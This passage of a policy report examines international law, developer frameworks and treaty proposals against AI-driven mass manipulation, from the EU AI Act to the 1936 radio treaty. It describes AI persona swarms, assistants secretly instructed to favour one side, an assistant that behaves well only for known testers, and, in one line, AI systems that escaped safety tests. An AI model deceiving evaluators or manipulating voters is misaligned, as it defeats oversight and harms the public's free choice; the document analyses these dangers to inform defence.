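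The Human Rights Committee reviews reports from governments. It can also hear complaints from individuals, but only against states that have accepted a separate protocol, which the United States has not done. The committee's decisions carry moral and legal weight, but it cannot enforce them.

### Interfering in another country's affairs

International law also forbids states from intervening in matters that another state has the right to decide for itself. The International Court of Justice explained this rule in 1986, when it found against the United States for supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. It listed the choice of a political system among the protected matters, so elections qualify. But it held that intervention is unlawful only if it uses coercion.

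Arming rebels is coercive, but posting on social media is much less clearly so. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential 2017 guide by international lawyers, distinguishes coercion from persuasion and propaganda. On that view, a foreign state could legally try to convince voters that their president is incompetent, and perhaps even lie about him.

Some governments interpret the rule more widely. Germany's 2021 position paper on cyberspace argues that a state could break it by using disinformation to incite riots that seriously disrupt an election. Britain has said that manipulating an electoral system to change the result is an unlawful intervention.

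The rule applies most clearly to campaigns that obstruct voting. A fake message that sends voters to the wrong polling station on the wrong day, for example, comes close to coercion because it can prevent them from voting. It is doubtful whether the rule covers synthetic consensus, such as a swarm that makes a candidate look popular, because people remain free to vote as they like, though they may choose for a bad reason. One could argue that covert deception also takes away a free choice, but states have not agreed on that interpretation.

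The rule binds only states. An operation by a private consultancy would breach it only if a state was responsible for the operation, for example by directing or controlling it. Even if the targeted state can prove this, it can usually take the case to the International Court of Justice only if both states have accepted the court's jurisdiction.

### United Nations principles and the Munich accord

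The UN Secretary-General's *Global Principles for Information Integrity*, issued in June 2024, are recommendations that governments did not negotiate. They call for public trust and resilience, better commercial incentives, more control for users, independent media, and greater transparency and access for researchers. The *Global Digital Compact*, which governments negotiated and the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, calls on AI companies to develop safeguards and ways to identify AI-generated material. It also led to the scientific panel whose report is discussed above.

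Neither document would stop a manipulation campaign, because they don't prohibit particular uses of AI and nobody can punish a government or company for ignoring them. They may still matter if they give governments a shared vocabulary and a starting point for later agreements. Several binding treaties, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, grew out of non-binding declarations.

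Twenty companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X, made more specific promises at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, where they signed an accord on the deceptive use of AI in that year's elections. They agreed to develop ways to trace and detect deceptive material, respond when it appeared on their platforms, and be open with the public about their policies.

The accord covered convincing fake audio, images and video of candidates and election officials, as well as fakes that gave voters false information about how to vote. It would have covered the fake Biden call in New Hampshire a month before the signing. But it left out text, so the companies made no promise about chatbots or swarms that persuade through text. The accord had no independent inspector and no penalties. It also applied only to the 2024 elections, so it did not cover the deepfake of Senator Ossoff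 two years later.

### Thresholds that developers set themselves

AI developers also publish frameworks that describe which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model acquires them. Most concentrate on risks other than manipulation. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agree on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour. Manipulation is not among them, though it is on the EU's list.

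Google DeepMind and OpenAI changed their policies on manipulation in opposite directions in 2025. In September, DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale. DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. Akbulut and colleagues explain the tests behind that result and extend them in their experiments.

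DeepMind's threshold is open to interpretation because the company decides what counts as "substantial" or "severe" and specifies no number of percentage points. But the threshold requires the company to keep testing, which can reveal a dangerous increase in persuasiveness before a model is released.

OpenAI began tracking persuasion as a risk in 2023. The highest level on its scale was for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interests. It rated GPT-4o "medium", two levels lower. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which now covers only dangers that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It decided that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria, and that many of the problems persuasion raises needed solutions from society as a whole.

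OpenAI still forbids the use of its products for political manipulation and bans accounts that run influence operations. Its investigations of such accounts have exposed real campaigns, which a test before release cannot do. But they can find only customers who misuse a model, and OpenAI could not use them to tell whether its next model was far more persuasive than the last.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm also fits poorly with the catastrophe researchers describe. A country could lose the ability to remove its government even if there were no mass deaths and nobody calculated the economic loss. DeepMind's approach protects better against a sudden rise in capability and OpenAI's investigations protect better against present misuse, so a careful developer would do both. Either company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes.

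### Where the rules leave gaps

Four kinds of manipulation are especially difficult to reach under the existing rules:

| Gap | EU AI Act and its Code | Council of Europe convention, not yet in force | Human rights and non-intervention law | Voluntary measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State actors | The ban covers public bodies, with an exception for national security. Fining a foreign government would be very difficult. | Members must protect democracy but may claim the national security exception. | A state that manipulates its own voters probably violates the covenant. A foreign campaign is clearly unlawful only if it is coercive. | No penalty for states that ignore UN principles |
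| Military operations | Outside the Act if the use is exclusively military | Outside the convention | The law still applies, but armed forces can hide their role. | Companies can ban military accounts that they detect. |
| Open-weight models | The ban applies to people who use these models, but regulators may never find them. Small models usually escape the systemic-risk duties. | No specific rule | No specific rule | The developer cannot monitor private copies or withdraw them. |
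| Persuasion by true statements | Covered only if the technique is manipulative and significant harm is reasonably likely | No specific rule | Freedom of expression usually protects it. | DeepMind's tests count changes of mind caused by true statements as well as false ones. |

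## Proposals for new international action

Campaigners, scientists and some governments want new international action to close these gaps. By the end of November 2026, none of their proposals had produced a binding rule against manipulating a population with AI. The most ambitious proposal is a treaty that would forbid certain uses of AI. Others are to investigate influence operations, test how persuasive models are or make fake accounts harder to create.

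### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that should never be allowed. It calls for an agreement by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Bengio and Ressa, who chair the UN's scientific panel.

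The signatories list "large-scale manipulation of individuals" among the dangers of AI, next to engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. But the text they signed does not draw a red line against manipulation, or against anything else. The organisers give examples of possible red lines on their website, though they do not endorse any particular one. Three of the examples concern manipulation:

- Impersonation: nobody may use AI systems that deceive people into believing they are talking to a human.
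- Superhuman persuasion: nobody may deploy a system that is demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and use it to manipulate large populations, for instance through a coordinated operation aimed at an election.
- Children: nobody may use AI to facilitate hidden or manipulative interactions with minors.

A ban on impersonation would cover AI swarms and experiments like the one on Reddit, but not an assistant that gives slanted answers but is labeled as AI.

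The proposed ban on superhuman persuasion would miss many swarms. A swarm can mislead people about what their neighbours think even if none of its personas argues better than a human expert. It is also unclear which models would count as superhuman. The AI that beat debate champions in typed conversations lost its lead over the coached debaters when researchers limited its messages to roughly the length and speed of theirs. A ban on secretly coordinated AI personas, however persuasive each one is, would address the danger better.

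The main political objection is that governments will not agree to such bans in time. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global rules may be possible only after a crisis. Waiting for a crisis would be especially risky with manipulation, because the damage could build up for years without any single event that alarms everyone. If the crisis came when a government won power through manipulation, that government would be unlikely to agree to a ban.

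The organisers reply that countries have agreed on binding rules before, even during the Cold War. They also point to the 1997 treaty against landmines, which smaller powers and campaigners secured although the largest military powers refused to join. A coalition of countries could likewise ban undisclosed AI personas within its borders, and platforms that wanted to keep their users there would have to help enforce the ban. The coalition would have much less power over a state that ran the personas from abroad.

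### Whether governments met the deadline

Governments had not reached the agreement by late November and showed no sign of doing so before the end of the year. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking them to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

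The organisers' suggested steps were less ambitious than their demand. They asked for working red lines by the end of 2026, but their own plan would only have started treaty negotiations by then. Most of the steps have not led to the results they hoped for:

| Step the organisers suggested | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| The UN's scientific panel publishes a brief on red lines. | Its first brief was about losing control of AI. |
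| States endorse the first red lines at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. | 86 countries signed a declaration with no concrete commitments to regulate AI. |
| The UN's Global Dialogue produces a document that lists red lines in July 2026. | The co-chairs published a summary that no government had negotiated. |
| By the end of 2026, a General Assembly resolution invites treaty negotiations, or a group of willing states launches them. | 21 countries called for tighter control of AI but did not launch negotiations. |

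The Delhi declaration had the widest support. The United States and China both backed it, but critics called it too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026).

The statement signed by the 21 countries and the European Commission is more specific. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and other countries asked for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance and call states together when AI passed agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The leaders were responding mainly to AI systems that had escaped safety tests and broken into real computers, and Stanciuc's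 account does not mention manipulation.

A treaty on AI manipulation could take many years to negotiate, judging by the talks on autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed these weapons for more than a decade, and seven of them proposed starting negotiations on binding rules in 2026. On 21 November the countries at the talks agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Manipulation is harder to recognise than a weapon, so negotiators might need even longer to agree on a ban.

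The organisers of the red lines campaign see more progress. They held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six dangers, including mass manipulation, came up independently every time. This suggests that experts would want manipulation on a list of red lines. It is weaker evidence of what governments would accept, because the organisers chose whom to invite and a workshop does not commit anyone to a treaty.

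### The UN's Global Dialogue

The General Assembly resolution that created the scientific panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all 193 UN members. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, Guterres set out four priorities there: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

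A country can discover that an assistant gives slanted answers in its own language only if someone there can test it. In November, Guterres called for help so that countries could test AI in their local contexts, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He said a UN-supported network for building such skills already had 27 centres.

The meeting's two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary afterwards. The United Nations' *FAQ* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

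- AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh it against the risks
- the gap between countries that can build and govern AI and those that cannot
- human rights, especially the protection of children
- the need for international cooperation

None of the four mentions manipulation, disinformation or information integrity, the UN's term for keeping public information accurate and reliable. But participants at the side events discussed AI-driven disinformation, and the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, warned that people could use AI for propaganda and "against information integrity", according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. The omission therefore suggests that the co-chairs did not see enough agreement to list the subject.

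Some groups had asked for much more. In January, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a declaration on AI and information integrity. In May, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked the Dialogue to recommend red lines. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, the coalition and several other civil-society groups asked the co-chairs after the meeting to include a prohibition on "manipulative AI design" in their summary. They also wanted a working group on information integrity. The areas of convergence include neither the prohibition nor the working group.

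Governments do not negotiate at the Dialogue, so an obvious objection is that it cannot restrain anyone. The UN says the absence of negotiations is deliberate, because it lets countries take part on an equal footing, without the pressure of bargaining over a text, and build a shared understanding over several years. That is a good reason to hold the meeting, but the Dialogue meets only once a year and companies can change their models in a few months. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its discussions will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, which led to the creation of the Dialogue.

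Guterres spoke more directly about manipulation than the co-chairs did. He told the Security Council on 24 November that "parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace," according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said AI-driven falsehoods had already weakened trust in institutions, but researchers have yet to establish this. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to build the framework he asked for.

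### An observatory for influence operations

Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", which would help investigators combine evidence. At present each investigator sees only part of an operation. In the Dark Clark case, for example, OpenAI could read what the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to write, but only people in Peru could say what had happened in the schools. The observatory would work roughly like this:

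1. It collects a narrow set of technical data, in a form that protects users' privacy.
2. Journalists, civil-society groups and whistleblowers add what they have found.
3. Approved researchers analyse the data in a secure environment.
4. If a serious operation crosses borders, impartial international investigators check the claims and publish a verified report.
5. National regulators use the report as evidence for their own penalties or sanctions. The observatory does not punish anyone itself.

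The researchers called for a "UN-backed" observatory in their 2025 preprint, but their 2026 *Science* article describes a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and multilateral institutions. The UN could still belong to this network without leading it. That is an advantage because a body that depends on UN members for money and approval might hesitate to accuse one of them. But a loose network may have no one clearly responsible for funding it or settling disagreements between its members. The researchers still ask governments to "launch" the observatory, so it is unclear who would be in charge.

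Publicity could also help any operators who want people to know about a swarm. However, rumours about manipulation spread whether or not anyone has checked them, and a verified report could show that an operation had reached very few people.

The observatory is still only a proposal. In Romania, an independent report from such a body could have helped voters, and the court that annulled the election, to judge the intelligence documents. But the court ruled within two weeks of the first round, and international investigators would struggle to work that fast.

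### Regulating systems rather than posts

At the United Nations briefing on the scientific panel's report in July, Ressa argued that governments should regulate "the persuasion and manipulation machinery itself" instead of policing individual posts. She said rules about posts would always fall behind systems that produce posts automatically. She called the shift from moderating content to regulating how systems work the most urgent change in policy, and said the panel took the same position in its report. That claim is hard to reconcile with the panel's policy of making no recommendations, because calling a policy change the most urgent amounts to recommending it.

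Suppose thousands of posts falsely claim that polling stations in farming areas have closed. A regulator who polices content has to decide which posts are false and order the platform to remove them, while one who polices systems asks how one operator could open thousands of accounts, why the platform showed their posts to so many people and who made money from them. The table gives some rules that could follow from policing systems. The first three come from Schroeder and colleagues, and the last two illustrate how a similar idea might apply to AI assistants.

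| Part of the system | Possible rule | What it would make harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking of posts | Platforms give less weight to likes and reposts from fake accounts. | Making a view look popular |
| Payments | Platforms pay nothing for content that a malicious swarm has spread. | Running swarms for profit |
| Audience figures | Platforms publish audited figures on automated traffic. | Hiding how much of an audience is fake |
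| Post-training | Companies report any training that rewards a model for changing users' opinions. | Secretly building a more persuasive assistant |
| Standing instructions | Independent auditors can read the instructions that a company gives its assistant. | Secretly telling an assistant to favour one side |

Schroeder and colleagues do not want to rely on voluntary action by platforms, because fake accounts can increase the activity that earns platforms money. They suggest removing rule-breaking platforms from app stores or advertising markets. For a company that depends on advertising, this could be a stronger threat than a fine.

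The same power could help a government control what people read. An official who can decide how a platform ranks posts can bury criticism without ordering anyone to delete it. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that governments could use such rules to punish platforms selectively. They propose judging whether accounts are genuine and independent, rather than whether their posts are true. This works fairly well for swarms, because the deception is about who is speaking.

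This approach works less well for a slanted assistant, which has no fake accounts to find. An auditor who found no suspicious instruction would have to read the assistant's answers and judge whether they favoured one side, which is again a judgment about content. A regulator also cannot simply forbid every method that makes a chatbot more persuasive, because one such method is to tell the model to supply facts and evidence, which many users want.

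The proposals from Ressa and from Schroeder and colleagues go further than the EU's Digital Services Act, but governments have not agreed even on a worldwide version of that law.

### Common tests of persuasion

Google DeepMind tests its models for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI's framework no longer covers persuasion. A government therefore cannot compare the two companies' models from their safety reports. Schroeder and colleagues want leading developers to submit their models to standardised persuasion "stress-tests". A fair test would use the same questions for every model, recruit similar participants, compare the models with the same human persuaders and follow up with participants later.

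Such a test would need many participants but would not be very expensive. To have about a four in five chance of detecting a real difference between two models, researchers need roughly this many people for each model:

16 × (standard deviation of the ratings)² ÷ (difference to detect)²

Assuming that people's ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the researchers need about 1,100 people per model to detect a difference of three points and 10,000 to detect a difference of one point. Chen and colleagues estimated that recruitment through Prolific costs $2.39 per conversation, so the larger test would cost about $24,000 per model. Follow-up surveys would add to the cost, but a company that trains a leading model could still afford the test.

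Governments are moving towards common testing of AI, though not of persuasion in particular. On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced an agreement in which governments and seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, supported independent evaluations of AI. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that a public directory would list non-sensitive results. Malicious use could include manipulation, but the reported terms do not specify this. The announcement included no timetable or penalties.

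A company's model could pass the test and later become dangerous if someone else trained it to persuade, as the British researchers did with a small open-source model. Testers could therefore give each open-weight model a fixed amount of persuasion training and measure it again. They would have to keep the retrained model secure, because it would be the kind of model they were worried about.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

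Guterres wants countries to be open about serious AI incidents, much as airlines report near misses so that other airlines can avoid the same mistake. The 21 countries that signed the September statement want governments to share reports of such incidents. Manipulation is a good subject for these reports because the people behind it move from one company's models to another's, as one operator apparently did from OpenAI to Anthropic. With a shared system, Anthropic might have learned of that operator sooner.

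A slant that changes opinions over five years may never produce an obvious incident, unlike a plane crash, which happens at a known time and place. Companies would therefore have to report what they discover without waiting for proof of harm. They could report a network of AI personas, a hidden instruction to favour a candidate, or planted articles that had changed a chatbot's answers. They could also report near misses, such as an update they withdrew before release because it pushed users towards one party.

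A company that had ordered the slant would not report itself, so the system would also need to protect employees who reported it. In their statements, the governments support sharing reports in general terms, but they have not agreed on what counts as a manipulation incident.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A "proof-of-personhood" scheme could provide the stronger proof that a user is human that Schroeder and colleagues want. In a typical scheme, an organisation such as a bank or government office checks once that someone is a real person and gives them a digital credential. When the person opens an account, the platform can confirm that the credential is valid and that nobody has already used it there, without learning the person's name.

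This partly answers the objection that dissidents need anonymity, because they could post under a false name and still prove that they were human. The researchers also suggest periodically re-verifying accounts, in case criminals have taken them over, and charging a small subscription fee. At one dollar a month, a swarm of 5,000 personas would cost $60,000 a year, which might stop a petty fraudster but which a state could easily afford.

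An international scheme would also have to settle whose credentials to trust. If every government issued them to its own citizens, a government that wanted to run a swarm could invent citizens. Platforms could show which country had issued a credential, so that a persona with a Russian credential could not pass for a Peruvian farmer. This would make foreign operations harder, but it would not stop a government from deceiving its own people, and the label could put exiles at risk by revealing their nationality. Internationally, proof of personhood is still an idea from researchers, and none of the government commitments described above include it.

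### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the organisations that build advanced AI. At the July briefing, Ressa said American institutions had produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese institutions 35, compared with 13 from the rest of the world.

The United States and China have already agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of their agenda before President Trump and President Xi met in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the meeting, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

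There is no public evidence that the dialogue covers the manipulation of populations. It would be a difficult subject, because each government suspects the other of running influence operations and neither would want to reveal its own. They would also disagree about what to forbid. China's government might describe foreign reporting about its dissidents as manipulation, while the American government would defend it as free speech.

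The two governments might still agree on something narrower, such as how to handle fakes during a military crisis. If a convincing recording of an American admiral ordering an attack spread online during a confrontation over Taiwan, both governments would benefit from a quick way to check whether it was real. But a denial through the incident channel would help only if the other side believed it, and the liar's dividend makes denials harder to believe.

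## Whether an agreement could be defined, verified and enforced

Governments that wanted to ban AI manipulation would have to agree on what to forbid, keep the ban from becoming an excuse for censorship, find out who broke it and be willing to obey it themselves. In 1936, twenty-eight governments signed a treaty against harmful radio propaganda. It achieved little, even though a radio broadcast is much easier to trace than a fake account.

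### Three possible rules

Suppose that negotiators are considering three rules:

- Disclosure: nobody may let an AI system pose as a person.
- Coordination: nobody may secretly control a group of accounts that appear independent of each other.
- Training: nobody may train a model to deceive voters.

They test the rules on three campaigns. A health ministry promotes a vaccine through a chatbot labelled as AI, and privately asks 200 doctors to recommend the vaccine on social media. A political party buys advertisements, uses AI to write emails that its candidate signs, and sends supporters suggested posts. A foreign intelligence service runs 5,000 AI personas that pose as local people and complain that the courts are corrupt.

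| Rule | Health ministry | Political party | Foreign swarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Allows the labelled chatbot, but could catch a doctor who lets AI answer messages in her name | Could catch the emails, though politicians have always signed letters that their staff wrote | Catches the personas, but would miss real people who post what a central AI writes for them |
| Coordination | Could catch the doctors if they don't mention the ministry's request | Could catch supporters who post the party's words as their own | Catches the swarm, whether software or people run the accounts |
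| Training | Does not apply, because nobody is voting | Misses advertisements that mislead people with true statements | Misses the swarm, because an ordinary model can play the personas without special training |

The disclosure rule is the easiest to understand, but negotiators would have to decide how much AI help makes a person's message count as an AI's. They could exempt messages that a person has read and approved, much as the EU does for some published text. The operator of a swarm could exploit that exemption cheaply, because one worker who spent ten seconds on each post could approve 2,880 in an eight-hour day.

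The coordination rule comes closest to addressing the main harm of a swarm, synthetic consensus. But it could also cover ordinary campaigning, which involves a lot of private coordination. The doctors and the party's supporters are real people who presumably believe what they post. Negotiators could exempt them by limiting the rule to accounts that an organisation creates or pays for while hiding its role.

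The training rule would catch the least misconduct, although it appears to target the worst kind. It does not cover an attack on the courts in a year without an election. An inspector would also have to prove what the developers intended. A party could end up with a deceptive model unintentionally. In the British experiments, models told to supply facts made more false claims, although nobody had asked them to lie.

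Deception is also hard to define when the individual statements are true. Baade (2018), in *Fake News and International Law*, separates false news, which is invented, from distorted news, which arranges accurate facts to suggest a false conclusion. His main example is the "Lisa case" of January 2016, when Russian television reported a relative's claim that foreigners in Berlin had abducted and raped a 13-year-old girl. The police found that the claim was false, and her phone data showed that she had been at a friend's home. The Russian-funded outlets RT and Sputnik reported the official statements accurately, but presented the case as a sign that refugees had made German cities unsafe. More than 700 people demonstrated outside the Chancellery in Berlin. Baade classifies the RT and Sputnik coverage as distorted, so a ban on false statements would probably have missed it.

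A narrower rule would work better than any of the three. It could forbid governments, parties and companies from creating or paying for accounts that pose as independent people while the organisation controls what they publish. This would ban the swarm but allow the ministry's chatbot, the party's advertisements and unpaid supporters. It would not cover a slanted assistant, which needs a separate rule on audits. It would also ban police officers from posing as teenagers online to find child abusers, so it would need an exception for criminal investigations, which an intelligence service might exploit.

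### How a ban could become censorship

Governments that censor their own citizens have already proposed international rules on harmful information. In September 2011, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the United Nations a draft resolution, the *International code of conduct for information security*. States that chose to follow it would cooperate in curbing information that "undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability", even if the information was true and its source was known. If a foreign newspaper accurately reported that a minister had taken bribes and people protested, the minister's government could ask other countries to help suppress the report.

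The 2011 draft also committed states to respecting people's right to find and share information, provided those people complied with national law. A government could therefore ban a newspaper and still claim to follow the code. The sponsors, joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, submitted a revised version in January 2015. McKune's line-by-line comparison shows that the revision replaced the reference to national law with one to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It also added a pledge not to use information technology to interfere in other states' internal affairs in order to undermine their stability.

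McKune (2015) argues in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* that the revision changed little, although it looks like a concession. The new text mainly quotes the part of the covenant that lets states restrict expression, and it does not mention privacy. She points out that the UN's Human Rights Committee requires such restrictions to be necessary and proportionate, and that the sponsors' pervasive controls on political content do not meet this standard.

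The United States and other countries objected to governments alone deciding internet policy and wanted companies, engineers and civil society to take part. Russia, China and many developing countries replied that this arrangement favoured the West, where the most powerful internet companies and institutions were based. Their complaint gained credibility in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. *Seizing the Diplomatic Initiative to Control Cyber Conflict* (2015) warned that the code could be divisive, and the General Assembly has never adopted it.

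Rights groups have raised the same objection to a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 warned that a draft UN convention on cybercrime could criminalise protected speech and help police pursue it across borders. An agreement on manipulation would carry a similar danger if it required countries to help each other investigate offenders.

A rule about who controls an account is safer than one about stability or truth, because a court can apply it without deciding whether the posts were right. But it could still hurt dissidents. Five exiles from a dictatorship who run 30 accounts under false names are secretly coordinating, and the dictator could use a treaty against this to make their host country expose them. The treaty should therefore restrict governments, parties and large companies, and give no government new powers over individuals. This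 would leave small extremist groups to national criminal law, which is a gap, but a smaller danger than giving governments worldwide the power to unmask critics.

Baade reaches a similar conclusion about news. He thinks governments can sensibly regulate false news but must tolerate distorted news, because they could too easily abuse a ban on it. He prefers a free and varied press, supported by good public information from the government. This argument is sound for countries with a free press, but it offers little to people whose government owns the newspapers and the main AI assistant.

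### What an inspector could observe

An agreement on AI manipulation would be harder to verify than one on missiles or chemical weapons. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, and a government cannot move one overnight. Inspectors can weigh a declared stock of chemical weapons and take samples at a factory. An AI model is a file, and the computers that run a swarm of AI-controlled accounts can also run a translation service. Inspectors allowed into an intelligence headquarters might see only office computers. An operator can also delete 5,000 accounts in minutes and create others elsewhere.

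Most of the useful evidence is therefore held by platforms and AI companies, or is available to anyone who tests a public assistant.

| Evidence | What it can show | How an operator could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform data on logins, devices and payments | One operator controls many accounts | Rent devices and internet connections in the target country |
| An AI company's records of requests | Who asked for the posts, and sometimes why | Run a model on private computers |
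| Tests of a public assistant | Its answers favour one side | Recognise the testers and give them balanced answers |
| Provenance marks, which record how a file was made | Which camera or program produced a recording | Remove the marks, or use a program that doesn't add them |

Testing an assistant is the most practical of these. Suppose an assistant should treat two candidates equally but favours one in 55 per cent of its answers. Testers would need about 800 independent answers for a four in five chance of detecting the slant, and they could collect them in a day. They would have to use ordinary accounts, because a company could program the assistant to behave well for known inspectors, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pass emissions tests. They could still miss a slant aimed only at users in one district, or one that appears only after weeks of conversation.

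Provenance marks are better at confirming that a recording is real than at exposing a fake. If a news agency's camera signs each video, viewers can check that nobody has altered it. But an unsigned video may also be genuine, because a whistleblower may have an old phone or may remove the marks to protect herself. Provenance marks would therefore not end the liar's dividend, which is the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake.

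Investigators must link the accounts to a government as well as to each other. Baade explains that a state is responsible for a company's actions if it instructed, directed or controlled them. Under the International Court of Justice's test, this requires "effective control", which even heavy funding does not prove. RT and Sputnik, for example, depend on Russian government money but are legally separate from the state. Investigators could therefore show that one Moscow marketing firm ran all 5,000 personas and got most of its income from the government, and still fail to prove that Russia was legally responsible. They might also be wrong about the link to Moscow, since another country could plant Russian phrases in the files.

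Negotiators could avoid much of this difficulty by making each state responsible for stopping operations run from its territory, whoever ordered them. The accuser would then have to prove where the operators were, but not who gave the orders. The 1936 radio treaty similarly required its members to stop certain broadcasts from their territory and to include suitable conditions in private stations' licences. A government running the operation would probably deny that it could find the operators. But after several well-documented requests, its denials would be hard to believe, and other countries could impose sanctions on the firms involved.

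### Models that anyone can copy

A treaty can't recall an open-weight model, because people can keep copies that nobody else knows about. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, and fits on a cheap memory stick. In the British experiments, a small model of this kind that researchers had trained to persuade was as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

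*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) explains why controls on models tend to weaken over time. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A treaty covering every model above a fixed level of ability would require supervising more and more developers, and eventually perhaps individuals. Some developers also release models without any safeguards.

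Developers can make some dangerous knowledge harder to recover by training a model to forget it. This might work for the details of a virus, but persuasion depends on skills that also have legitimate uses. A model that can explain a tax clearly, answer objections and write in a farmer's voice has most of the skills a swarm needs, and removing them would ruin the model for teachers and translators.

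Banning open models would also have a political drawback. Bernardi and colleagues note that open release spreads decision-making power and lets outsiders examine the models. If only three companies could offer a capable assistant, a government that wanted to slant what people read would need to threaten only those three.

An agreement would therefore work better if it focused on what an operator cannot copy for free, such as old accounts with real followers, advertising and a place in a platform's recommendations. Countries could still require persuasion tests before release, which would give them a last chance to delay an unusually dangerous model. But once someone has published the model, only the platforms can keep a private copy's output from reaching a mass audience.

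### The radio treaty of 1936

The closest precedent for a ban on mass manipulation dates from the 1930s, when governments were using radio to stir up each other's populations. The text is in the League of Nations' *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1937), which the signatories agreed in Geneva in September 1936. Each member promised to do four things:

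1. Stop broadcasts that harmed international understanding by inciting people in any country to threaten a member's internal order or security.
2. Ensure that its stations did not incite war against another member.
3. Stop harmful broadcasts that the people responsible knew, or should have known, to be false, and correct harmful mistakes quickly.
4. Ensure, especially in a crisis, that stations checked their information about international relations.

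If diplomacy failed to settle a dispute, members would go to arbitration or court. The promise about internal order had the same flaw as the later information-security codes, since a dictator could use it to demand that a neighbour silence his exiled opponents. The promise about false statements was much more precise.

The countries that most needed restraining did not join. Italy withdrew its delegation just before the signing and Hungary refused to sign, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936). Germany and Japan never joined. Neither did the United States, which feared the treaty would conflict with its constitutional protection of free speech. The Soviet Union signed but declared that the treaty should create no formal obligations between states without diplomatic relations, as the League of Nations recorded. Belgium declared that the treaty did not affect any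 right it had to jam improper foreign broadcasts.

The treaty took effect in April 1938, and about 20 countries had joined by the time war broke out in September 1939. Grandin (1939) wrote in *The Political Use of the Radio* that broadcasting was often used to incite hatred throughout the world. The treaty clearly did not stop the propaganda that had prompted it, though it may have had some effect on its members.

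According to the United Nations treaty record, the Soviet Union did not ratify the treaty until 1983. It refused to accept arbitration without its consent and reserved the right to take "any measures" to protect its interests. East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Afghanistan and Mongolia joined in 1984 and 1985, and also rejected compulsory arbitration. The Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain withdrew between 1982 and 1985. France explained that its new broadcasting law did not appear compatible with the treaty. A democracy that gives broadcasters more freedom finds it harder to promise other governments what those broadcasters will and won't say, and the same would be true of social media.

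The treaty is still in force, and Russia is still a member. Its main problem was states' reluctance to obey it rather than verification, since anyone with a receiver could hear a broadcast and its source was usually obvious. An agreement on AI swarms would face the same reluctance, and verifying compliance would also require finding operators who hide.

### What governments would gain and lose

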